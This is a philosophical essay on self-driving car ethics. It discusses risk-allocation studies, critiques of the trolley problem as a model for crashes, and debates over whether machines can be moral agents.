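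Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured how much such design choices can shift risk in ordinary traffic. They simulated 683 scenes at junctions, merging points and on a highway, using three versions of the same planning software. One version minimised risk as seen from the self-driving car, another minimised risk as seen from the other road users, and the third minimised the average of the two. Compared with the version that considered only the car, the averaging version raised the car's risk score by 7 to 9% and lowered the other road users' scores by 8 to 22%. The version that considered only other road users had the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car.

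These scores come from a model, not from counts of injuries. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths and, unlike real drivers, never reacted to the car. But the simulations do show that changing whose risk the software counts can alter how the car drives. At one T-junction, the self-regarding car turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the other two versions waited for it to pass.

Software that learns to drive can differ in the same way. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) tested several trained driving programs behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The program the researchers designed to drive ethically stayed behind the bicycle. A version of it without one component tried a risky overtake, as did a rival program. The researchers picked this single scene to illustrate their method,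 so it is weak evidence of how often such differences occur.

### What experts would have the car do

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about a similar situation. All but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The researchers first asked what a self-driving car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They then showed a video of a car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The passenger has an important meeting and the opposite lane is empty, but crossing the solid double yellow line into it is forbidden.

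The researchers sorted the answers to the opening questions into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, legality, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom, and used the same categories for the reasons people gave about the cyclist. Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the bicycle mostly mentioned the law and safety. Only one, the only specialist in the legal side of self-driving cars, said that it *should* stay behind. Several others said it should overtake, even across the double line, arguing that a car crawling along behind can make a cyclist nervous, hold up traffic and annoy the people stuck in it. Experts on both sides appealed to safety. One said that a car that put zero risk first might never move.

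The interviews can't show what most experts think. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals. Because they asked what would happen next, only some experts volunteered a view about what should happen. The experts also made different assumptions. Some expected a human driver to take control and overtake, and one thought British law would allow the manoeuvre because the cyclist was slow.

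Suryana and colleagues proposed that a car should always put safety first, obey the law by default, and depart from it for reasons such as comfort or efficiency only if safety is "fully maintained". But overtaking a cyclist almost always changes someone's risk. Someone still has to decide how much extra risk is small enough to ignore, and the proposal includes no method for deciding.

### Does obeying the law settle it?

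A company might prefer to leave moral decisions to legislators and program its cars to obey traffic law. That would settle many questions, such as who goes first at a junction. It would also be easy to defend in court, and engineers would not have to choose moral rules for everyone else.

Goodall replied that traffic law relies heavily on the driver's common sense. Virginia lets drivers cross certain lines if they can do so "safely", but software can only estimate the probability that a road is clear. That estimate might be 98% or 99.99%, and an engineer has to choose how high it must be before the car crosses. The right threshold might also depend on whether the thing in the road is a plastic bag or a person who has fallen over.

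The law leaves other choices to drivers. Most lanes are nearly twice as wide as a car, and the law hardly regulates where in the lane to drive. Many US states require drivers to leave at least three feet when they pass a cyclist, but a car can obey that rule by leaving either three feet or six. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so it wouldn't require the car at the crossing to stay put and protect the pedestrian. Strict obedience to the law can also be dangerous. Google acknowledged letting its cars exceed the speed limit when driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic would be a hazard.

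Legislators could fill many of these gaps. Goodall accepted that enough laws, written precisely enough for a computer to apply, would solve the problem, though he thought current law fell far short of that. But legislators would then have to decide how much of other people's time a cyclist's safety is worth, which is the same moral decision the engineers wanted to avoid.

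## Is the trolley problem a good model of what a car faces?

Most moral choices in ordinary driving concern small risks, but the usual example is still a forced choice between deaths. Philosophers have argued since about 2016 over whether that example helps. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) presented much of the case against it, using a crash that at first looks just like a trolley case. A self-driving car is carrying five passengers when a lorry leaves its lane and heads straight for the car. If the car stays in its lane, the collision will kill all five. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will kill an elderly man walking there.

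### Nobody on the road knows the outcome

The bystander at the switch knows that either five people or one will die, but Nyholm and Smids point out that the car has far less information. It may be able to identify the type of lorry and so its empty weight, but not its load. The lorry driver might steer back, or brake half a second before the impact. The passengers' chances of survival depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may jump clear.

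Goodall made the same objection in his 2016 paper on risk management, with a more ordinary example. A car estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. It has to decide whether to change lanes.

Nyholm and Smids concluded that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. Many people would think it wrong to save five passengers by swerving into a pedestrian if this was certain to kill him. But many of them would probably swerve if the chance of killing him was 1%. Trolley cases never involve judgments about risk.

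Keeling (2019) gives the fullest defence of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He replies that choosing under risk still requires a value for each outcome as well as a probability, as in Goodall's formula for scoring crashes. He thinks trolley cases can help with the values because they show which features of an outcome matter. For instance, they may show that killing someone is worse than letting someone die.

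Invented numbers can illustrate this in the lorry case. Suppose three passengers die on average if the car stays in its lane, all five survive if it swerves, and killing the pedestrian is k times as bad as letting a passenger die. The car should then swerve if k times the chance of killing him is less than three. That means k must be below 3 if his death is certain, below 30 if the chance is 10%, and below 300 if it is 1%. Someone who thinks killing is ten times as bad would stay in the lane if his death were certain, but swerve at either of the lower chances. So a single view about killing can explain both reactions Nyholm and Smids describe, and a trolley case is a reasonable place to look for that view.

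The reply has a gap, because multiplying k by a probability is already a moral assumption. People who believe in a right not to be killed may not think that a 1% chance of violating it is a hundredth as bad as violating it. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich 2018) quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who reviewed four decades of principles drawn from trolley cases and found that "none can handle the problem of garden-variety risk". Keeling accepts that risk adds a further problem but doesn't solve it.

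A solution might need a numerical risk threshold, like the one in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*. In the paper's model, the car has a duty not to harm anyone, and in one worked example it cannot fulfil that duty because every available path puts everybody's risk above 0.2. A trolley case might help to justify the duty, but it doesn't help in choosing 0.2 over 0.1 as the threshold.

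### The designer is not standing at a switch

The bystander in the trolley problem is alone, has seconds to act, and may consider only a handful of facts, whereas engineers, lawyers, regulators and the public have years to decide how a car should behave and can consider anything they think relevant. Nyholm and Smids add that this difference might change which principle is right. Minimising expected deaths seems more reasonable as a policy for a fleet than as a standard for judging what a frightened driver did.

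Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases leave out responsibility. The philosopher Allen Wood had complained that the law forbids real bystanders to touch railway switches and would hold them criminally responsible for any deaths they caused. Nyholm and Smids thought Wood went too far in dismissing trolley cases altogether, but they agreed that to decide sensibly how a car should crash, people must also ask who will be held responsible.

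Keeling replies that adding considerations doesn't remove the ones already there. If the difference between killing and letting die matters, it still matters when the manufacturer also has special duties to its passengers. This is true of some considerations, but others affect whether a distinction matters. Most people think killing is worse than letting die, but few think so when the person killed is a gunman and the people saved are his targets. So a distinction that matters in a trolley case may no longer matter once we add facts about who caused the danger.

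Thought experiments can also describe decisions that people make in advance. In 1996, the American philosopher Frances Kamm, who has written extensively about trolley cases, imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its programmers must choose between two policies: always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if this means running into pedestrians, or never do so. The complaint about one-off choices doesn't apply to this example.

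Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls Kamm's ambulance example but reports that she sees important differences between it and the ethics of real self-driving cars. In a June 2019 talk in Granada, mentioned in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* by Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, Kamm argued against treating these cars' crashes as instances of the trolley problem. Part of the disagreement is about what "trolley problem" means. For Kamm, it is the question of why some people, using some methods, may kill a few to save many, while others, using other methods, may not. The case of a car that must hit either five people or one raises that question only when it is compared with another case.

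### Could the car still choose?

Himmelreich is himself a critic of the trolley problem as a model, but he rejects the common objection that such crashes hardly ever happen, because even very rare ones will occur over enough miles. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* adds that a car's general control system determines how it crashes even if nobody has written a rule for crashing.

Himmelreich offers what he considers a better argument, which is that the two conditions for a trolley case probably rarely occur together. The car must be unable to avoid a collision, but it must also have enough control to choose what it hits. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't choose. If they are working and the car is moving slowly, it may have time to choose, but driving into a wall would only injure the passenger, so the two harms are no longer equal. At a speed high enough to kill the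 passenger, the car may have too little control left. Himmelreich says only that the conditions "might be inconsistent", because the answer depends on engineering facts that he can't settle.

The argument works best for cases like the tunnel, where the passenger could die. It works less well when both possible victims are pedestrians, since a car can kill a pedestrian at speeds that hardly endanger its passenger.

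In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, Davnall (2019) considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves, with no other vehicle involved. She concludes that it should always brake in a straight line.

Her reason is that a tyre can supply only a limited force before it starts to slide, and a sliding tyre grips the road less well than a rolling one. Braking and steering both draw on that limited force, so a car that steers hard has less grip left for braking and will be moving faster if it hits something. If it exceeds the limit, it skids and may spin. It might then crash sideways, which is much more dangerous for the people inside. Davnall cites figures that put a driver's risk of death in a crash at 30 miles per hour at 3% for a frontal impact and 25% for a side impact.

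She also doubts that the car could know enough to justify swerving. It might see two people on the pavement and miss a third standing behind them. Children in the road might jump back onto the pavement, into the car's new path.

A rough calculation supports only part of this. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and a car that uses 60% of its grip to steer still has 80% for braking. Davnall writes instead that the two forces simply add. The table is based on tyres that can change the car's velocity by 8 metres per second every second. It treats the car as a single point and leaves out the time needed to turn the wheels.

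| Situation | Brake in a straight line | Brake at 80% and steer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, person 10 metres ahead | Hits the person at 21 km/h | Moves 2 metres sideways, still doing 33 km/h |
| 100 km/h, person 30 metres ahead | Hits the person at 61 km/h | Moves almost 4 metres sideways, still doing 74 km/h |

Davnall is right that a swerving car hits harder than a braking one if somebody is standing in its new path. But the difference is 12 or 13 km/h, which isn't obviously enough to justify braking into five people instead of swerving into one. And if the next lane is empty, the car at 100 km/h might avoid the crash by swerving, so her claim that a car should never prefer to swerve looks too strong.

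Her better argument is that a car can misjudge the road surface or who is standing where. The swerves in the table use all the available grip, so a wet patch could turn either of them into a skid. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from spinning, reduces that danger but can't create more grip. Braking in a straight line is therefore a sensible default when the car is unsure. Davnall reports that Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's project, said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

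In the lorry case, the lorry keeps coming even if the car stops. Davnall calls the question of whether to swerve "absurdly complex" and doesn't claim to have solved the case. She says only that braking is a policy worth considering.

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a similar rule on moral grounds. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless it can do so without putting others at risk, even if one should divert the trolley in the standard case. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibility is divided among the people involved. If he is right, someone could answer the trolley question correctly and still give the car the wrong instruction.

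### What the car was doing three seconds earlier

A trolley case begins when it is too late to brake. In *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings Institution paper, Roff (2018) argues that starting there hides the decisions that matter most. A self-driving car makes a long series of choices, each of which affects the situations it faces next.

Roff expected such cars to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the car can't see the whole situation, so it keeps a set of probabilities about it, known as a belief. Each action brings a reward or a cost and leads to a new situation, where the car updates its belief and acts again. The software looks for a policy, a rule linking beliefs to actions, that earns the most reward over time. To do this it needs a value function, which estimates how much reward the car can expect from a given point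 onwards. In simplified form,

value of an action = reward now + discount × expected value of the next situation.

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roff's example is a tired academic with a paper to finish. A nap would be rewarding straight away, but she will get more sleep in total if she drinks a coffee, finishes the paper and goes to bed early.

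Suppose a parked van three seconds ahead of a car hides part of the pavement. Slowing down now carries a penalty of 2 points. If the car keeps its speed, there is a 1% chance that it will hit someone stepping out from behind the van. The penalty for that is 1,000 points, so the expected penalty is 10. The software plans in steps of a tenth of a second, which puts the van 30 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the expected penalty shrinks to 7.4 and the car slows down, but with a factor of 0.9 it shrinks to about 0.4 and the car keeps going.

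The numbers are invented, but a setting that looks purely technical can matter more to pedestrians than any rule about whom to hit, because with the second discount the car would more often end up unable to stop. Systems that learn to drive with large neural networks may not contain this exact formula, but their developers still have to decide how far into the future to count rewards during training.

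Roff also argues that trolley cases would be poor training material. Software that learns from rewards needs many attempts and makes many mistakes. She cites a drone that researchers let crash 11,500 times while it learned to fly. A car would need hundreds or thousands of simulated dilemmas, and somebody would first have to specify the right answer to each. This could be a reason to think harder about which outcomes are worse, which is what Keeling uses trolley cases for, as much as a reason to drop the subject, as Roff concludes.

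### Testing a principle and testing a car

Keeling argues that even if no car ever faces a trolley case, the cases could still be relevant, because imaginary situations can sometimes teach us about real ones. His example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law predicts the behaviour of many real gases well. The comparison is somewhat weaker for ethics, because physicists have measured how far real gases depart from the law, while nobody has a similar way to measure how far a moral principle holds beyond the case that suggested it.

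Keeling's best example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let him slide into the crowd, killing several people, or it can accelerate into him, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, and most people would probably agree. But if avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to run him down. It doesn't matter how often this happens, because one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a principle meant to cover every case.

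Kamm uses cases in this way to build principles as well as to refute them. Under her Principle of Permissible Harm, roughly, killing one person may be justified if the event that kills him also saves the larger number, but not if that event is merely a means to saving them. Hitting the motorcyclist is a means of stopping his skid, so the principle forbids it. In the lorry case, the swerve itself saves the passengers and the pedestrian's death doesn't help them, so the principle seems to permit swerving. A formula that only counted deaths would treat the two cases alike. It remains an open question whether Kamm's distinction should decide how cars drive, and Lawlor would reject the swerve anyway.

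Goodall wanted the debate to move on from trolley cases, but he too thought they were useful as stress tests. Someone who proposes that cars should always maximise safety can test the rule on the case of the two motorcyclists and see that it would have the car hit the one wearing a helmet. He also thought stark examples helped in conversations and short articles, where it is hard to set out probabilities and costs. Pamela Robinson, a philosopher who has worked on ethical algorithms for cars, told Pacific Standard, in *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?*, that the clear case helps with people who doubt that ethics matters here at all. Goodall worried that it can backfire, since a critic who shows that the example is unrealistic may think the whole subject can be dismissed.

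A trolley case is still not a suitable test for a car. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) criticises researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of examples and a way to score performance on them. Benchmarks work for recognising objects in photographs because each photograph has a correct label. A moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so researchers compare the machine's choices with people's answers to a survey such as the Moral Machine. The score therefore measures only how closely the machine matches popular opinion.

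LaCroix calls it a category mistake to use moral dilemmas to test whether a car is ethical. He argues that a thought experiment can show only that, if people have certain intuitions about the cases, a certain distinction explains why. He worries that a company could advertise a car as ethical because it scored well on a set of dilemmas. Someone who thinks morality is only shared opinion could reply that a survey is the best test available. LaCroix accepts this, but says that researchers often present their results as if they had measured something other than opinion.

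He goes too far when he says that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answers. Hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may kill a healthy patient for his organs, and a machine that recommended it would fail a fair test. But passing would prove very little, because a car could give the popular answer to every dilemma in the set and still drive too fast past parked vans.

Some philosophers have designed crash algorithms, which take a description of a dilemma and return the permitted actions. Keeling also concedes that these face a "decisive objection", because a real car won't know how many people are involved or what their chances of survival are, and because modern driving software doesn't generally work by applying explicit rules. He thinks trolley cases should instead help designers understand what makes an action right, and leave open how the car should choose that action.

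The trolley case therefore fails as a model of traffic. The car doesn't know the outcomes, it usually has little control left by the time a crash is certain, and the choices that most affect who gets hurt come earlier. The case also can't be used to certify that a car decides ethically, for the reason LaCroix gives. But a rule such as "always minimise harm" is supposed to hold in every situation, including ones that never happen, so the case of the skidding motorcyclist still counts against it despite these objections.

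Nyholm, one of the original critics, wrote in 2023 that comparing car crashes with the trolley problem is bound to be useful, at least indirectly, because listing the differences shows what matters on the road. The same reasoning would justify almost any bad analogy.

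## Do machines lack morality, and would that make their choices worse?

If some driving decisions are moral, the argument still depends on two claims, that making those decisions well requires morality and that machines have none. Philosophers who make the second claim disagree about what machines lack. Some say judgment, and others say reasons, feelings or remorse. The answer matters because a lack of judgment might change how a car drives, but a lack of remorse might not.

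### What kind of ethical machine is a self-driving car?

James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* offers a useful way to ask how much morality a car already has. A self-driving car is certainly an ethical-impact agent, meaning a machine whose use has ethical consequences, but so is almost every other machine. Moor includes a digital watch because it helps its owner get to appointments on time.

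The car is also an implicit ethical agent because safety is built into it, but designers can build in vices too. If a company made its robotaxis less careful in the poor half of a city, the cars would be implicit unethical agents, like Moor's example of a computer infected with a virus that makes it send spam.

An explicit ethical agent works out for itself what to do, even when moral principles conflict. Moor described such machines as acting from ethics, not just according to it. Driving software that scores paths by expected harm does a little of this, but it uses the weights it is given and can't consider anything its developers left out of the formula. In an end-to-end system, engineers may not find anything that represents harm. So today's cars are explicit ethical agents in a narrow sense at best. Hardly anyone would call them full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free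 will.

Moor didn't think good decisions required a full ethical agent. A chess program has no consciousness or free will, but it plays well because it gets the right information and processes it well. He proposed testing a robot's competence one area at a time, by comparing its decisions with people's and asking it for justifications. He thought the most serious obstacle was that computers lacked common sense, though he added that robots were improving. Other philosophers see obstacles that better engineering might never remove.

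### Can anyone write morality down?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. One of them concerns codifiability, the property morality would have if people could write it down completely as rules that anyone could apply without further judgment:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
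2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgment.

The second premise draws on John McDowell's 1979 argument that any moral code, however subtle, will eventually seem wrong in some case if applied mechanically. Patrick Lin's tree branch is a small example. A car that never crosses a double yellow line will stop for a branch blocking its lane, so it needs an exception for obstacles. But slow cyclists and funeral processions are also obstacles, so the exception soon needs its own exceptions.

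Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. On his view, the same fact can count in favour of one action and against another. A passenger's enjoyment is usually a reason to do something, but if she enjoys frightening cyclists, her enjoyment makes the action worse.

The second premise doesn't depend on such a radical view. John Stuart Mill believed in moral rules, but he thought human affairs were so complicated that the rules needed exceptions. Modern defenders of moral rules also accept that people need sensitivity and imagination to apply them. For example, "Slow down near vulnerable people" is a good rule, but drivers can follow it only if they can tell who is vulnerable.

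To support the first premise, Purves and his co-authors cited Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI. Dreyfus argued that a computer must follow explicit instructions, and that no instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to act skilfully.

This was a fair description of the programs Dreyfus first criticised, but much driving software no longer works that way. Programmers don't write the rules a neural network uses to recognise a bicycle, and language models now answer moral questions that nobody wrote a rule for.

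Purves and his co-authors could reply that a trained network is still a list of instructions. A clerk with enough paper could work through its arithmetic without knowing that it had anything to do with cyclists. That is true, but the argument then uses "code" in a different sense in each premise. McDowell was talking about rules that people could state in moral terms, such as "keep your promises". He didn't show that no calculation, however long, could produce the judgments of a sensible person. Anyone who tried to show this would also have to explain how brains produce such judgments, since no single brain cell exercises moral judgment either.

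Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, says that if the problem is codifying morality, it lies in how people program machines. Moor had already pointed out that people make good ethical decisions without an algorithm, so lacking one can't be enough to rule out a machine from making them too.

Learning from human drivers also has problems. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a car that watches them will learn common behavior, including speeding and tailgating, rather than ethical behavior. They also doubt that it would see enough hard cases. American roads had 77 injuries and about one death per 100 million miles in 2013, and each dangerous situation is different, so a car would have to follow one driver for several lifetimes to see enough of them. If it learned from millions of drivers instead, it would pick up the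 habits of the majority.

Another difficulty is that developers have to train a system on things they can measure. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer and so tells it not to make them cry. The machine will then not vaccinate children, because injections make them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but crying is still only a proxy for suffering, and the machine may go wrong in the next unfamiliar case. Similarly, developers who penalise hard braking because passengers dislike it might end up with a car that is slow to brake for a child.

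Learning systems undermine the claim that machines *cannot* have moral judgment, but they may still have very little of it. Purves and his co-authors intended the stronger claim, that machines cannot have it, and held that their argument, if correct, would apply to every future machine. They also considered that if the argument was wrong and a machine became an excellent moral agent, people might have to hand all their moral decisions over to it.

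### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and his co-authors have another objection, which applies even if the machine does nothing wrong. They describe a sociopathic soldier who joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and fights for a country defending itself against invasion. He kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill and uses no more force than he should. But he never treats the fact that an action would hurt someone as a reason against it. They expect readers to find it disturbing to send such a man to war, and they think sending an autonomous weapon is disturbing for the same reason.

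One argument against letting machines decide who dies has three premises. Anyone who makes life-and-death decisions must act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires taking it as a reason, which involves something like a belief that it counts in favour of the act. Machines have no such attitudes. The conclusion is that a machine that decides who dies does something wrong even if it always picks the right target.

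The premise about life and death comes from the theory of just war, which requires a state to go to war with the right intention. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the traditional theory doesn't extend this requirement to everything a soldier does in battle, although some respected philosophers think it should apply there too. The requirement is even less obvious for traffic. A driver who stops at a crossing only because a police car is behind him has still done everything he owes the pedestrian, though she may think less of him.

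Semler challenges the premise that machines can't take anything as a reason. Her example is Aleks, who can take a short way home that injures a bystander or a longer one that hurts nobody. Aleks responds to a moral reason if he notices the possible injury, counts it against the short route, and would have chosen differently had nobody been there. She argues that none of this requires conscious experience. A self-driving car already does a crude version of it, since it brakes for a pedestrian and wouldn't have braked on an empty road. But Semler also requires the agent to recognise the injury as a moral reason, and it is hard to see how a cost function would distinguish a moral reason from a reason to avoid potholes.

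The soldier may also be less comparable to a machine than he seems, because a car has no grudges or career that could lead it to break the rules. A real man with no concern for others is likely to break them when it suits him, and readers may find it hard to ignore this even though the example rules it out.

Purves and his co-authors also anticipated the reply that armies already contain some sociopaths because screening is difficult. They answered that failing to keep out a few differs from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. Deploying a robotaxi fleet is also a policy, so if their comparison holds for cars, nobody can excuse it as a screening failure.

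### Does moral agency need feelings?

Véliz argues that a moral agent must be sentient, by which she means at least able to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but experiences nothing. Véliz's moral zombies donate to charity and betray people just as humans do, but never feel sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms are partial moral zombies, because they now make some of the decisions that moral agents make.

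Véliz argues that a moral agent has to govern itself and answer to others for what it does. Both involve responding to moral reasons, and a reason is something an agent cares about because the agent understands why it matters. A being that has never felt anything can't care, so she concludes that it can't be a moral agent. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. She writes that for an AI that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a number for how much each one weighs, and a cost function does represent values in roughly this way.

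One of her examples is a self-driving car, which can't develop a desire to see the countryside and disobey an owner who needs to get to work. The example shows that the car doesn't set its own goals, but not that it would drive better if it did. The owner would probably prefer a car that doesn't set its own goals.

If Véliz is right, Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same thing, and no insentient car can be more than an implicit ethical agent. One could resist this by denying that moral agency requires a mind, as Floridi and Sanders (2004) do in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, where they defend "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. To judge it, people choose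 some observable features of its behaviour and set a threshold. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

Whether a car meets these conditions depends on how closely one looks, as Floridi and Sanders accept. A passenger sees a machine that adapts to traffic. An engineer may see software that can't change its own rules and stays the same until the company updates it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* relies on a similar contrast between the user's view and the designer's. If the designer can see that a fixed table controls the machine, the machine is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

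Engineers could at least apply the threshold test without knowing anything about the car's inner life. But if the threshold is never injuring anyone, the test is so strict that almost any large fleet will eventually count as evil. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, so the moral thinking still happens outside the car.

Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as responsible, so Floridi and Sanders can't attribute moral agency to machines without also attributing responsibility. She worries that calling algorithms moral agents would let their designers escape blame. The dispute is partly about the term "moral agent", since she could agree that people can judge a machine's actions without knowing whether it has a mind, and still refuse to call it a moral agent.

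Semler's argument is harder for her to answer, because Semler accepts that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, but argues that the abilities this requires could all exist without consciousness. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. People can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine what the octopus feels.

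Véliz allows that people can understand a pain they haven't felt. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what some pain is like. Semler asks why a little experience of pain should let someone understand the rest of morality. Having been sad doesn't teach a person what depression is like, and someone who has never been a refugee can still understand that being one matters morally.

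The evidence from humans doesn't settle the dispute. Véliz cites psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent but lack guilt and sympathy, and research suggesting that people who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But psychopaths feel pain, and they differ from other people in several ways. Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents, or that problems with rational self-control explain their behaviour. She admits that no known being understands morality without consciousness, so her conclusion is partly speculative.

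Semler also doesn't claim that present AI systems are moral agents. She associates moral understanding with abilities such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong, which a program that only plans paths can't do. If she is right, a lack of consciousness doesn't rule out a moral car, but nobody has shown that one exists.

### Remorse and the person who decides

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, starts with Adam, who must decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, Zack. Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a philosopher who spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family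 first. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He downloads an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about a funny noise in his car. Relying on advice seems sensible for both of them. If the mechanic is wrong, Charles can tell himself he made a reasonable choice. But if Adam comes to think he wronged his father, the app's recommendation won't comfort him.

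Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a calculation doesn't. A decision belongs to someone in this way only if it makes sense that they might feel remorse for it, or that guilt might blight their life. Sparrow argues that people can credit a being with remorse only if it has an expressive face and body and lives among them. Machines don't meet these conditions, so in Sparrow's view their decisions are never really theirs, and they cannot act ethically however well people program them.

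Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is running out, and he sees that Hal knows him better than any person does. He asks Hal which choice best fits his values and his father's, and accepts that he will have to live with the result. Gogoshin thinks, plausibly, that this Adam doesn't deserve the same criticism. If so, the problem in the original story may be that Adam stopped thinking, rather than that a machine advised him.

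In the new version, Hal is an adviser, and Gogoshin grants that it may have no values of its own, so the story doesn't show that a machine can be a moral agent.

Gogoshin also suggests that morality may work through remorse in human beings without requiring it. Remorse is a punishment for behaving badly that helps people behave better next time, but a machine might improve in some other way. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* offers a practical version of this idea, arguing that military robots will sometimes make mistakes and so should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. After a robotaxi crashes, engineers can correct the software in every car in the fleet, whereas a remorseful driver improves only her own driving. Sparrow could fairly reply that a software update is not remorse, and a victim's family might want somebody to be sorry.

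Sparrow's example assumes that the app is as good as a panel of experts. So even if Adam decides in the wrong way, the example gives no reason to think he makes the wrong choice. Sparrow concludes that human beings do all the ethics involved in putting AI on the roads, and that designers or users become responsible for what the machine does, even in situations they couldn't anticipate. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high enough.

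### Does a car need to be a moral agent?

Etzioni and Etzioni agree that cars are not moral agents, but think they don't need to be. If a car has learned to speed, people can reprogram it rather than help it acquire better values, as they might with a teenager. Reprogramming the car doesn't wrong it, because it has no dignity to violate.

They would leave most moral decisions to the law. For choices the law leaves open, they propose an "ethics bot", a program that works out an owner's moral preferences from her past behaviour. If she buys recycled paper and drives a Prius, the bot might set her car to switch off its engine at stops. In rare crashes that neither the law nor the bot covers, they would have the car choose at random whom to harm and have no-fault insurance pay for the damage.

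Following the owner's preferences works well enough for choices about engines and fuel. But Etzioni and Etzioni assume that society leaves people free to make only choices that do no significant harm, while the law leaves drivers a good deal of control over other people's safety. They say the bot should decide whether the car stays close to the legal limit around pedestrians or gives them a wide margin. An inconsiderate owner's car would then drive inconsiderately, and pedestrians would have no say in it. It is also unclear whose preferences a robotaxi should follow, since the passenger may be in it for only ten minutes.

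Etzioni and Etzioni's argument depends on people staying involved. They distinguish AI that assists people from AI that replaces them, and they put Google's car without a steering wheel in the second group. They wrote that if machines replaced people and acted on their own, the machines would have to make moral decisions. Robotaxis now carry passengers in many cities with no human driver, which looks a lot like the situation the Etzionis hoped to avoid.

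A better defence of their view would be that the developers make the moral decisions in advance, as Sparrow says, though this covers only the situations they foresee. In others, the car will do something that no person chose, and whether that is sensible depends on how well its software handles unfamiliar situations.

### From "no morality" to "bad choices"

A car doesn't necessarily make bad choices just because it isn't a moral agent. Purves and his co-authors divide the mistakes a machine can make into three kinds, which gives us a way to check the step from lacking morality to choosing badly. An empirical mistake is about the facts, such as taking a cyclist for a signpost. A moral mistake is a wrong judgment about what to do despite having the facts right, such as recognising a fire hose and driving over it to save a minute. A practical mistake is a failure to carry out a good decision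 properly, such as rightly deciding to stop but braking too late.

A lack of morality should mainly cause moral mistakes, rather than failures of perception or equipment. In people the three are connected, since a driver who cares about cyclists looks out for them and maintains her brakes. But a car's lidar works equally well whether or not the car has any morality.

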